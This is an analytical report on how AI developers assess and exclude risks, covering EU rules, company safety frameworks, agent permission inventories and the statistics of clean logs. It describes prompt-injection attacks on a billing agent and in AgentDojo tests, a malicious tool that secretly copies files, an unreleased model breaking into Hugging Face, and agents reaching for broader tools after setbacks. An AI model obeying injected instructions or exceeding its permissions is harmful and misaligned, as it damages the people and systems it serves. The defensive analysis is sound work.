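A developer that makes the change deliberately must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the models' capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same.

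Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they set in advance. These points can depend on time, training, user access or affordances, such as the tools the model can use. For example, a developer could run a short set of tests whenever it connects the model to a new tool. Bad results can lead to a wider or full assessment.

These measures are a good way to handle conditions that change after an exclusion, but they rely on the developer noticing the change. A customer can add a delete tool to an agent without telling the developer. The Code partly reflects this limit, since it calls for developers to document how the model fits into other systems only as far as they are aware of it.

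### Models that resemble an assessed model

Developers can do less assessment work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they already understand. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it does most of the assessment work on Opus.

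The developer has to make the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates.

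The condition about known differences doesn't mention affordances, such as the tools a model can use. Suppose Haiku came with a tool for running programs on outside servers and Opus did not. Haiku would score lower on tests of ability but might be able to do more damage. The developer should still notice this risk when it looks for new ways the model could cause harm. If it only compares test scores, it could excuse the more dangerous product from most of the risk assessment.

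Another weakness is that developers can use an older model as the safe model in the comparison without its having gone through the full assessment, if it was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The developer needs to know enough about the older model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is about as close as the Code comes to accepting a clean record as proof of safety. The weakness matters less each year, because developers can't use the comparison for a new model that clearly outscores the older one.

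### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. Its strictest requirements for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which include safety parts of some regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring or judging whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that only answers invoice questions and issues refunds is probably not high-risk. If it isn't, the Act wouldn't require the company to do a risk assessment, so the company wouldn't have to assess deletion under the Act, although EU data protection law would still require it to keep personal records secure.

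If the company extended the agent to judge customers' creditworthiness as well, Article 9 would require whoever counts as the system's provider to run a continuous risk management process. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when used for its intended purpose. It must also evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

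The intended purpose is what the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore narrow the assessment by describing a narrow purpose, but the assessment must still cover foreseeable misuse. A customer hiding "delete my debt record" in a message to the agent is a fairly predictable example. Under the same article, the provider uses data collected after release to look for other risks. Logs can therefore lead it to add a risk, but the article doesn't make a lack of evidence in the logs a reason to remove one.

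Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information. This could exclude some broad social harms, but it would not exclude the risk from an unnecessary delete permission, which is easy to remove.

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system whose use is on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must, for example, perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A program that sorts loan applications by date might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that builds profiles of individual people.

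Under Article 6(4), the provider must document this assessment before the system goes on the market and show it to national authorities if they ask. This is a full exclusion. The recorded reason must concern what the system does and how it affects decisions, so a lack of complaints would not be enough.

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

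### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

AI companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually explicit criteria for what to include. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets all five of these:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
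- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with so few resources, using the tools that existed without advanced AI, for example in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

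Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also studies some capabilities that don't meet them, which it calls "research categories". These include acting alone for long periods, underperforming on purpose in tests, and undermining safeguards.

Past use is not one of the criteria. OpenAI notes that a net new risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. This is sensible, because some harms would be catastrophic the first time they happened, and a rule that required a past case could not prevent them.

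OpenAI judges whether a risk is "net new" against what was available at a fixed date. If it instead compared each model with whatever was available at the time, a risk that last year's model already posed would not count as new this year. Danger could then increase greatly through a series of small steps, none of which counted as new. However, OpenAI does allow itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

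"Measurable" is the hardest criterion to defend, since a risk doesn't get smaller because nobody can test for it. OpenAI says nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, but it keeps both among the research categories. Its reasons are that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and scarce material, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The scarce material is a reason to think the risk is lower, but the difficulty of studying the problem only explains why OpenAI can't tell how large the risk is.

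A danger threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model crosses it, but that is a reason to keep considering the risk and to use caution, which is partly what the research categories do. For example, if a model has dangerous cyber capabilities and can also act alone, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower reason: it judged that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, including its definition of severe harm. It chose instead to handle the problem by banning political manipulation and investigating misuse, and argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions.

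The EU Code doesn't let developers leave out manipulation, which is one of the four risks they must assess. OpenAI responded to the Code with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its framework under a Californian law. When OpenAI (2026) published the document on May 28, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer document covers all four of the Code's risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of them, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the fourth, manipulation. The document describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, which seems hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable levels. However, this document is only a public summary, and the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may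 contain more.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, since the harm depends on who runs the campaign, how many accounts they have and who reads the posts. But monitoring detects a campaign only after it has started, and only on services the developer can watch, so it seems better as an addition to advance testing than as a replacement.

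The severity limits also differ. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the newer document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A developer could therefore exclude the risk of a cyberattack on a hospital network that kills 300 people as not severe enough under the Preparedness Framework, but not under the newer document.

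### What other companies include

OpenAI says its criteria draw partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. The February 2025 version of that framework used four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta applied them to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons, and set no thresholds for loss of control.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had no comparable checklist. It set thresholds for several dangerous capabilities and added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations for further investigation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

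These companies build similar models and could read the same research. When one adds a risk that another has just removed, it is probably because they used different criteria rather than because their models differ much in how well they persuade people. Readers can't confirm this from the final list of risks alone, so the companies should publish their criteria and their reasons for each exclusion.

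### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

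Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
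| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The score for finding risks, which had the lowest median, covers whether a company justifies and documents the risks it leaves out. It also covers other things, such as how a company models the path from a capability to a harm, so it is only a rough guide to how well companies explain their exclusions.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks mostly cover risk categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a company never looks for a risk, it can't give a reason for leaving it out. In that respect the companies are well behind DOE, which compared two separately made lists of hazards before it excluded anything.

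Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. A log of changes and the reasons for them would let outsiders tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a limit, a company can decide what "too unlikely" and "too minor" mean after seeing the result.

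The scores are limited because the researchers assessed only what companies had written, and checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. A company's actual practice could therefore be better or worse than its score. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop their practices.

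Some of the documents have since changed. OpenAI's newer framework commits it to recording foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its justification for accepting a risk, as the Code requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These changes could improve OpenAI's score, but they don't by themselves show that it looks for risks outside its chosen categories.

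### The case for a narrow scope

OpenAI argues for tracking so few risks on the grounds that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. It sets a high bar to give the worst risks the attention they deserve. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the five criteria for deciding which capabilities OpenAI should prepare for in advance. OpenAI also releases models more often than it used to, and each extra category adds tests to every release. Its other policies and teams still cover many lesser harms.

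This is a reasonable defence of having priorities, but a weaker defence of requiring all five criteria at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. A danger that met only four of the five criteria would not receive the same scrutiny, however bad it was. The objection is strongest for capabilities that nobody has thought of, since nobody can name them or test for them in advance.

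The law may also encourage companies to promise little. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues explain, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A company that lists fewer risks and writes "as appropriate" therefore makes fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking. The EU's four compulsory risks reduce this problem, because a company that follows the Code can't avoid them by leaving them out of its own framework.

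OpenAI's rules are stricter about uncertainty when a risk is already on the list. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not show otherwise. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under this approach, the developer has to provide the evidence, and a lack of observed attacks doesn't count in the model's favour.

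OpenAI had been less careful about which models to monitor. One of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said that the incident and the evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards throughout training more urgent. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. That increase explains why a company would want to monitor only the models that seem to need it. By November, OpenAI was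 monitoring every internal deployment of its frontier models that used tools, so access to tools is now enough for such a model to be monitored, even if nobody expects it to misuse them.

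## How do developers find out which permissions an agent has and uses?

Developers start with an inventory of what the agent could do, which takes five steps:

1. List the agent's declared tools.
2. Work out what each of its credentials allows.
3. Trace which of those operations the agent can reach.
4. Compare them with the logs.
5. Label whatever the agent has never used.

The billing agent is small enough to work through in full.

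### How 12 tools become 40 operations

The company starts with the 12 tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP server, the program that provides the tools, can send a list of them with their descriptions and accepted inputs. The scanner in *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) requests this list first. If the server won't start, the scanner searches the source code for the places where the developers registered tools. If that also fails, it uses the README file, the introductory notes that come with the code, and treats what it finds there as weak evidence. The company should likewise note where it learned about each tool.

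A tool's description may not show everything the tool can access. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of MCP servers, notes that a description can say a tool handles local files without specifying which directories are allowed. The study infers a limit for each tool, then uses dummy credentials to test whether the tool discloses files it shouldn't. The billing agent's tool for reading a shared folder needs a similar test.

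Next, the company looks up what the agent's token permits on each system, which it can't learn from the tool list. This is where the 40 operations come from:

| System | Operations permitted | Used in 10,000 runs | Never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Invoices | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Payments | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Messages | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 9 | 31 |

The company built the 12 tools to use only 15 of these operations. The token also allows the other 25 because whoever issued it chose a ready-made "billing staff" role instead of picking operations one by one.

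The company must also check the agent's other credentials, including any keys in the tools' settings. If the agent sometimes works under a clerk's login, it has all of that clerk's permissions while doing so. Suppose the company also searches the shared folder and finds an administrator's password in an old set-up note. If that account allows 25 further operations and one of the tools lets the agent log in with it, the inventory grows to 65 operations, 56 of them unused. If the company then changes the password and deletes the note, the total returns to 40.

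The developers then check whether any of the 12 tools could carry out each of the 31 unused operations. One tool lets the agent write its own database queries, because customers sometimes ask questions that the other tools can't answer. A developer tries a delete command through this tool on a copy of the customer database, and it works, even though none of the tools has "delete" in its name.

| What the developers found | Unused operations | Example |
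|---|---|---|
| A tool exists for the operation, but the agent never called it | 6 | Cancelling a refund |
| No tool exists for it, but the query tool can carry it out | 8 | Deleting a customer record |
| The token permits it, but the developers found no tool that can carry it out | 17 | Changing the sales tax rate |

The agent could already perform 14 of the 31 operations, and a new tool for running its own programs might let it perform the other 17. The company should also record who needs each operation and how often. For operations in regular use, it should record both what is allowed and what the agent has done, such as the largest refund the token permits and the largest the agent has issued.

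Software can draft much of this list. *AgentBound* (2025) compared automatically generated permission lists with human-written ones for 48 MCP servers. Each list covered 17 kinds of access, such as reading files, and the two versions matched on 787 of the 816 entries, about 96%. One developer pointed out that some of the file permissions were unnecessary because the server didn't use local files. Both lists could still miss the same permission, so a match doesn't prove they are accurate. The categories are also much broader than a specific action such as deleting a customer record.

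### What code analysis, traces and access reports miss

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Unlike a log, it can find operations that nobody has ever used, but only in code that the tool can analyse. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The static part of the scanner searched for keywords and patterns associated with risky operations. It detected both Python servers but gave all seven JavaScript servers a risk score of zero because it couldn't analyse JavaScript. A company that recorded those zeros as "no risky operations found" would be excluding code from its risk assessment that nobody had examined.

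Dynamic analysis runs the program and watches what it does. Huang and colleagues ran nine unsafe servers in an isolated environment, sent them malicious inputs and recorded their use of files, commands and network connections. The scanner flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers got the same score despite having different flaws, so the scanner may have reacted to something else they had in common. The test included no safe servers, so it didn't measure how often the scanner raises false alarms.

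An execution trace is a record of the tool calls in a run and their results. If a trace shows the agent doing something, that is good evidence that the agent can do it. But traces cover only the requests that people made, and in most of the billing agent's 10,000 runs, people asked about invoices.

Cloud providers offer reports of unused access. *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends IAM Access Analyzer, a service that uses activity logs to find permissions an agent hasn't used. Such a service can check every agent's account every day. AWS also wants people to review the findings, because software can't determine whether an unused permission is needed for upcoming work.

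The most obvious problem with comparing permissions against logs is that logs can miss rare tasks. The billing agent's logs cover only ten weeks. If they run from March to May and the company writes off bad debts every December, the permission to write off debts will look unnecessary. A longer log helps, but developers could also find this out quickly by asking someone in the accounts department.

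The logs may be incomplete too. Suppose the customer database logs changes but not reads. The agent could then export every customer's details without leaving an entry, and "export records" would appear among the unused operations. Similarly, a log that records only successful operations omits a deletion that the agent attempted but the database refused. Before counting an operation as unused, a developer should perform it once in a test system and check that an entry appears.

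When accounts are shared, logs attribute other users' actions to the agent and some of the agent's actions to other users. For example, if a nightly clean-up program uses the billing agent's token, the log records the program's deletions as the agent's. Refunds that the agent issues under a clerk's login are listed as the clerk's. The company can fix this by giving the agent an account that nothing else uses, but it can't easily separate the entries already in the log.

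An agent can also cause an operation without performing it. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, an article about agents at customers of the security company Arrakis, describes agents that pass tasks to other agents. The second agent uses its own credentials and sends back the result, so the first agent benefits from permissions it doesn't hold. For example, the billing agent might ask an account-management agent to close a customer's account, and the log for the billing agent's token would show no deletion. To detect this, the company needs an inventory that includes what other agents will do on request, and a shared task number that links the agents' logs.

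### Agents that nobody runs any more

Whole agents, as well as single permissions, can be dormant. If the company tested an earlier version of the billing agent last year and never switched it off, that version may still have a working token. An inventory that covers only the current agent would miss the earlier version.

In October 2026 Arrakis published figures on how many of its customers' agents go unused, based on thousands of deployed agents it examined over 12 weeks. Help Net Security reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the past 60 days, and 44% had not run in the past 180. Someone outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that didn't verify who was sending the request. An agent started this way has all the access it had when it was last used.

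Some agents counted as "dormant" are working normally. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts may sit idle for about 90 days between runs, so it can count as dormant under the 60-day measure but not under the 180-day one. The 180-day figure of 44% is therefore the better guide to abandoned agents, though it could still include agents that run only once a year. Arrakis counted from each agent's last recorded run, so missing log entries would also make agents look idle for longer than they were.

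These are a security vendor's figures about its own customers, who may not resemble other companies, and the vendor has an interest in the problem looking large. There doesn't seem to be an independent survey of dormant agents to compare them with.

There is some independent evidence about the tools agents leave unused within a task, but it comes from artificial tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 sensitive tools in total. The researchers generated 100 harmless but complex requests, which involved 5.67 tools on average, or fewer than one in 20 of those available. Real users may need a different mix of tools, but it is unsurprising that most go unused in any one task.

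### AgenTRIM: testing the list by running the agent

*AgenTRIM*, published by Betser, Bose and colleagues at Fujitsu in January 2026, combines code analysis with execution traces to list an agent's permissions, then uses the list to limit the agent while it works.

Before deployment, AgenTRIM starts from the agent's main program file and follows its references to other files, collecting anything that looks like a tool. The resulting list contains many false entries, so a language model writes a request for each entry, designed to make the agent use that tool. AgenTRIM runs the agent on the request and keeps the tool only if the trace shows that the agent called it. The language model then writes a new description of each remaining tool based on the inputs and outputs in the trace.

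AgenTRIM next suggests tools that the code analysis might have missed and tests them the same way. Finally, it labels each tool by risk. By default, tools that make lasting changes are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk.

The researchers tested this on 500 agents, each with a random selection from a pool of 20 tools. AgenTRIM found 99.7% of the tools and listed no false ones. Without the step that runs the agent, the code analysis listed about 3.5 false tools for every real one. Asking the agents to list their own tools and checking the answers against traces found 93.8%, so an agent's own list is a fairly good start but incomplete.

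AgenTRIM was much worse at finding tools that the code analysis had missed. When the researchers removed 5 of the 20 tools from the initial list, the extra search raised the share found from 75% to only about 80%. With 15 removed, it rose from 25% to about 35%. The search found 94% to 98% of the tools when it had a list of possible tools to check, but that list included all 20. The search therefore works well only when developers already suspect which tools the agent has.

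One of the researchers' own examples shows a more serious weakness. They gave agents a malicious weather tool that secretly copied a protected system file, with a description written to persuade agents to choose it over similar tools. AgenTRIM replaced the description with a plain one, which said that the tool retrieves weather information for a given location. This made agents less likely to prefer the malicious tool, as the researchers intended, but the new description doesn't mention the file copying. A developer who relied on it could exclude the tool from the assessment as harmless. To establish what a tool can do, the developer would need to monitor file access as well as check inputs and outputs, as Huang and colleagues did.

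Once the agent is running, AgenTRIM changes the set of available tools at every step. The agent proposes one or more tool calls, and a fixed rule decides what it may use:

- If it proposes only low-risk tools, all the low-risk tools are available.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, just those tools are available.
- If it proposes a mixture, only the low-risk tools are available and the high-risk calls have to wait.

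A separate language model must also approve each high-risk call. It receives only a short summary of the user's request and the progress so far, not the agent's reasoning. Suppose someone asks the billing agent about an invoice, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to delete a customer. The query tool is high-risk because it can change records, so the approving model checks the delete command against the summary of a task about an invoice, and should reject it.

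The researchers tested this part on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with a prompt injection. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared AgenTRIM with an undefended agent and the benchmark's four standard defences, using an attack that presents the injected text as important instructions. The figures are averages over five runs:

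| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Selecting tools before the task starts | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| Detecting injected instructions | 5.0% | 40.6% | 26.8% |
| Marking where tool output begins and ends | 15.4% | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 11.9% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
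| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

AgenTRIM blocked the most attacks, and the agent completed more tasks with it than with no defence. Repeating the user's request allowed slightly more tasks to succeed than AgenTRIM did, but also about five times as many attacks. AgenTRIM made the agent about 1.8 times slower and doubled its cost. Betser and colleagues also report better overall results than several newer defences, but that comparison is much weaker than the one in the table because they took most of the newer defences' figures from papers that used different models or started from very different attack rates.

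Most of the remaining successes came from a single attack in the Slack tasks, where 12.7% of attacks still worked. The attack used injected text to try to make the agent visit a particular website, and it worked about half the time. AgenTRIM counted visiting a website as reading, so it had labelled the tool low-risk and didn't check the call. The label was in effect a screening decision, and it was wrong for this attack. The researchers accept that reading can be dangerous, for example when the agent reads medical records, and suggest that each organisation set its own labels. But labelling every tool high-risk substantially reduced the number of tasks the agent completed in their tests.

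AgenTRIM does not change the token. It lists tools rather than permissions, so it would find the billing agent's 12 tools but not the 17 operations that no tool can carry out. The company would still have to look those up on each system. A language model decides whether to approve high-risk calls, so blocking a deletion depends on that model's judgement, whereas a database rule can refuse every deletion.

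### Reasons borrowed from software security

Once the inventory is complete, the company needs acceptable reasons for setting items aside. Software suppliers have a standard set of reasons for a similar problem. Most programs include third-party components, and researchers keep finding flaws in them, but many of these flaws can't do harm in a particular product. A supplier can say so in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, which lists a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

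*Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five justifications for the status "not affected". CISA has since archived the document, but standards such as SPDX, a format for listing software components, still use the justifications. SPDX defines them in *VexJustificationType*.

A developer who claims that an agent will never delete anything has to rule out every way it could do so, just as a supplier who claims that nobody can exploit a software flaw has to rule out every way to exploit it. This is true even though an unused permission works as intended and so isn't a flaw. The developer's claim is harder to support because a model determines the agent's path while the agent runs, whereas a programmer fixes the possible paths through ordinary software in advance.

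| Justification | Meaning for software | Does it work for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the component | Yes, if none of the agent's credentials allows the operation and no other agent will perform it on request |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but without the faulty part | Yes, if the company has removed the operation from the system behind the tool |
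| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product can never run the faulty part | Only if something outside the model closes every route |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | An attacker can't influence the faulty part without exploiting another flaw | Rarely, because an agent reads text that attackers can write |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in protection blocks the attack | Yes, for a control that works whatever the model does |

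The third justification is the most tempting for an agent that has never used a permission, and the easiest to misuse. CISA requires that the product can *never* run the vulnerable code, and warns against assuming that execution follows a single path, because an attacker may be able to divert it. For example, an application that uses a security library only to generate random numbers never calls the library's faulty network functions. The billing agent has never used its deletion permission either, but the model could use it in the next run. This might happen without an attacker, since *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many agents move quickly to broader and more powerful tools after setbacks.

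The justification could work for the 17 operations that no tool can carry out, because the tools' code blocks them whatever the model outputs. The developers would have to show that the agent can't use the token to send requests outside the tools, and check again whenever they add a tool.

The fourth justification would apply to deletion if the company built a separate tool that took the customer's number from a form a clerk filled in and ignored anything the agent wrote. It does not apply to the query tool, because the agent writes the whole command and a customer's message can influence what it writes.

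For the fifth, CISA requires a protection that attackers can't subvert and users can't configure or disable. A database rule that blocks the agent's delete commands would meet this standard if neither the agent nor its customers could change the rule.

Even in ordinary software, these claims are hard to support. Alrich (2023), who took part in the group that developed the justifications, observed that only the last three require someone to prove a negative. The first two are also the safest to use for an agent, because a developer can check whether a permission exists without predicting what the model will do. CISA also leaves out chains of attacks that involve future or unknown risks. A developer should not copy that limit, because agents routinely combine tools.

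Researchers have begun to automate VEX decisions for agents. The method in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies a system as affected by a flaw only if it contains the faulty component and records of its activity show that all the conditions for an attack were met. Otherwise, the system is classified as not affected. In one example, a faulty component needs an outgoing network connection, but an enforced rule prevents any such connection, so "not affected" is reasonable. The method would give the same answer if the component just hadn't made a connection yet, which is much weaker evidence that the system is not affected.

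The researchers also tested the method with 10% to 30% of the activity records missing. Their fixed rules then tended towards "not affected", which they describe as conservative. This avoids false alarms, but it is the wrong bias for safety because a system with worse records looks safer. They report that 96% of the method's positive findings were correct and that it found 92% of the affected cases, but they measured this against their own rules rather than independent evidence of which flaws attackers could exploit.

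*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a related method that also takes into account whether the faulty code ran, but its possible results include "requires review" and "under investigation", which are better labels for an operation with missing records. The billing agent's permission to delete customer records needs neither label. The developers have already run the command through the query tool, so the agent is "affected" in VEX terms.

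## What does a record of no use prove?

In 10,000 runs, the billing agent never used 31 of the operations in its inventory, including the one that deletes a customer's record. That doesn't prove it won't use them later. An agent that wrongly deletes a record once in every 20,000 runs on average would more likely than not complete 10,000 runs without doing so. With a longer log, the company could rule out lower rates of use.

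### The rule of three

Suppose every run has the same chance, p, of a wrongful deletion, and no run affects any other. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give a record this clean less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

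Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the chance of an event per run when n runs have produced no events. The billing agent's log shows no wrongful deletions in 10,000 runs, so the bound is about 3 in 10,000. The agent makes roughly 50,000 runs a year, so the log is compatible with a rate of up to about 15 wrongful deletions a year.

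| Clean runs | Time needed | Upper bound per run | Deletions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 weeks | 0.03% | 15 |
| 50,000 | 1 year | 0.006% | 3 |
| 150,000 | 3 years | 0.002% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 60 years | 0.0001% | 0.05 |

The company would need 150,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one expected deletion a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one deletion in any given year would still be 63%. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 3 million clean runs, or 60 years, which is longer than most companies will keep the same billing agent.

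The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. If the company believes the rate is nearer one in a million, it may well be right, but the assessment should give a reason other than the log.

The 95% confidence level is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical research, recommends a formula that works for other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the billing agent's limit rises from 15 deletions a year to 23.

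Drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to logs. If the company's log catches only half of all deletions, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 30 deletions a year.

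A clean record is much better evidence against common behaviour than against rare behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security company APIsec, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates of harm. If none of 520 test prompts produces harm, the odds in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate rise by a factor of about 14. The odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. For rates a hundred times lower still, the odds barely change.

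Kaur also calculates that a single attempt to provoke the harm can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts, provided the attempt would usually succeed against an unsafe model and usually fail against a safe one. A few serious attempts to trick the billing agent into deleting a record could therefore be more informative than another year of questions about invoices.

### Conditions that few runs tested

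The company has 10,000 runs in total but little experience of unusual conditions. Suppose one of the agent's tools failed in 1% of the runs, perhaps because the invoice search timed out. Only 100 runs then show what the agent does after a tool fails, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3% for those conditions, a hundred times the overall bound.

Tool failures are worth examining separately. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that unexpected tool failures often cause misaligned behaviour. The finding that many agents turn to more powerful tools after setbacks is another reason to do so.

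While tools fail in only 1% of runs, the wide bound doesn't raise the overall risk estimate, because 3% of 1% is 0.03%, the same as the overall bound. But suppose the company moves its invoices to a cheaper server and tools start failing in 20% of runs. Deletions after failures could then occur in 20% × 3% = 0.6% of all runs. That is 20 times the original bound, or 300 deletions a year, even though the agent hasn't changed and its log still shows no deletions.

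The same calculation works for any condition. If its share of runs rises from w to w′, deletions under that condition could affect up to this share of all runs:

(w′ / w) × 3/n

The company therefore only needs to know how much more common the condition has become. If the condition never occurred in the log, w is zero and there is no bound. This happens with yearly tasks, such as writing off bad debts, that fall outside the ten weeks.

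Drug safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups for the same reason. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver damage gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the overall rate. If only 60 of the patients were over 80, the upper bound for that age group is 5%, and a doctor who prescribes the drug mainly in nursing homes should use the 5% figure.

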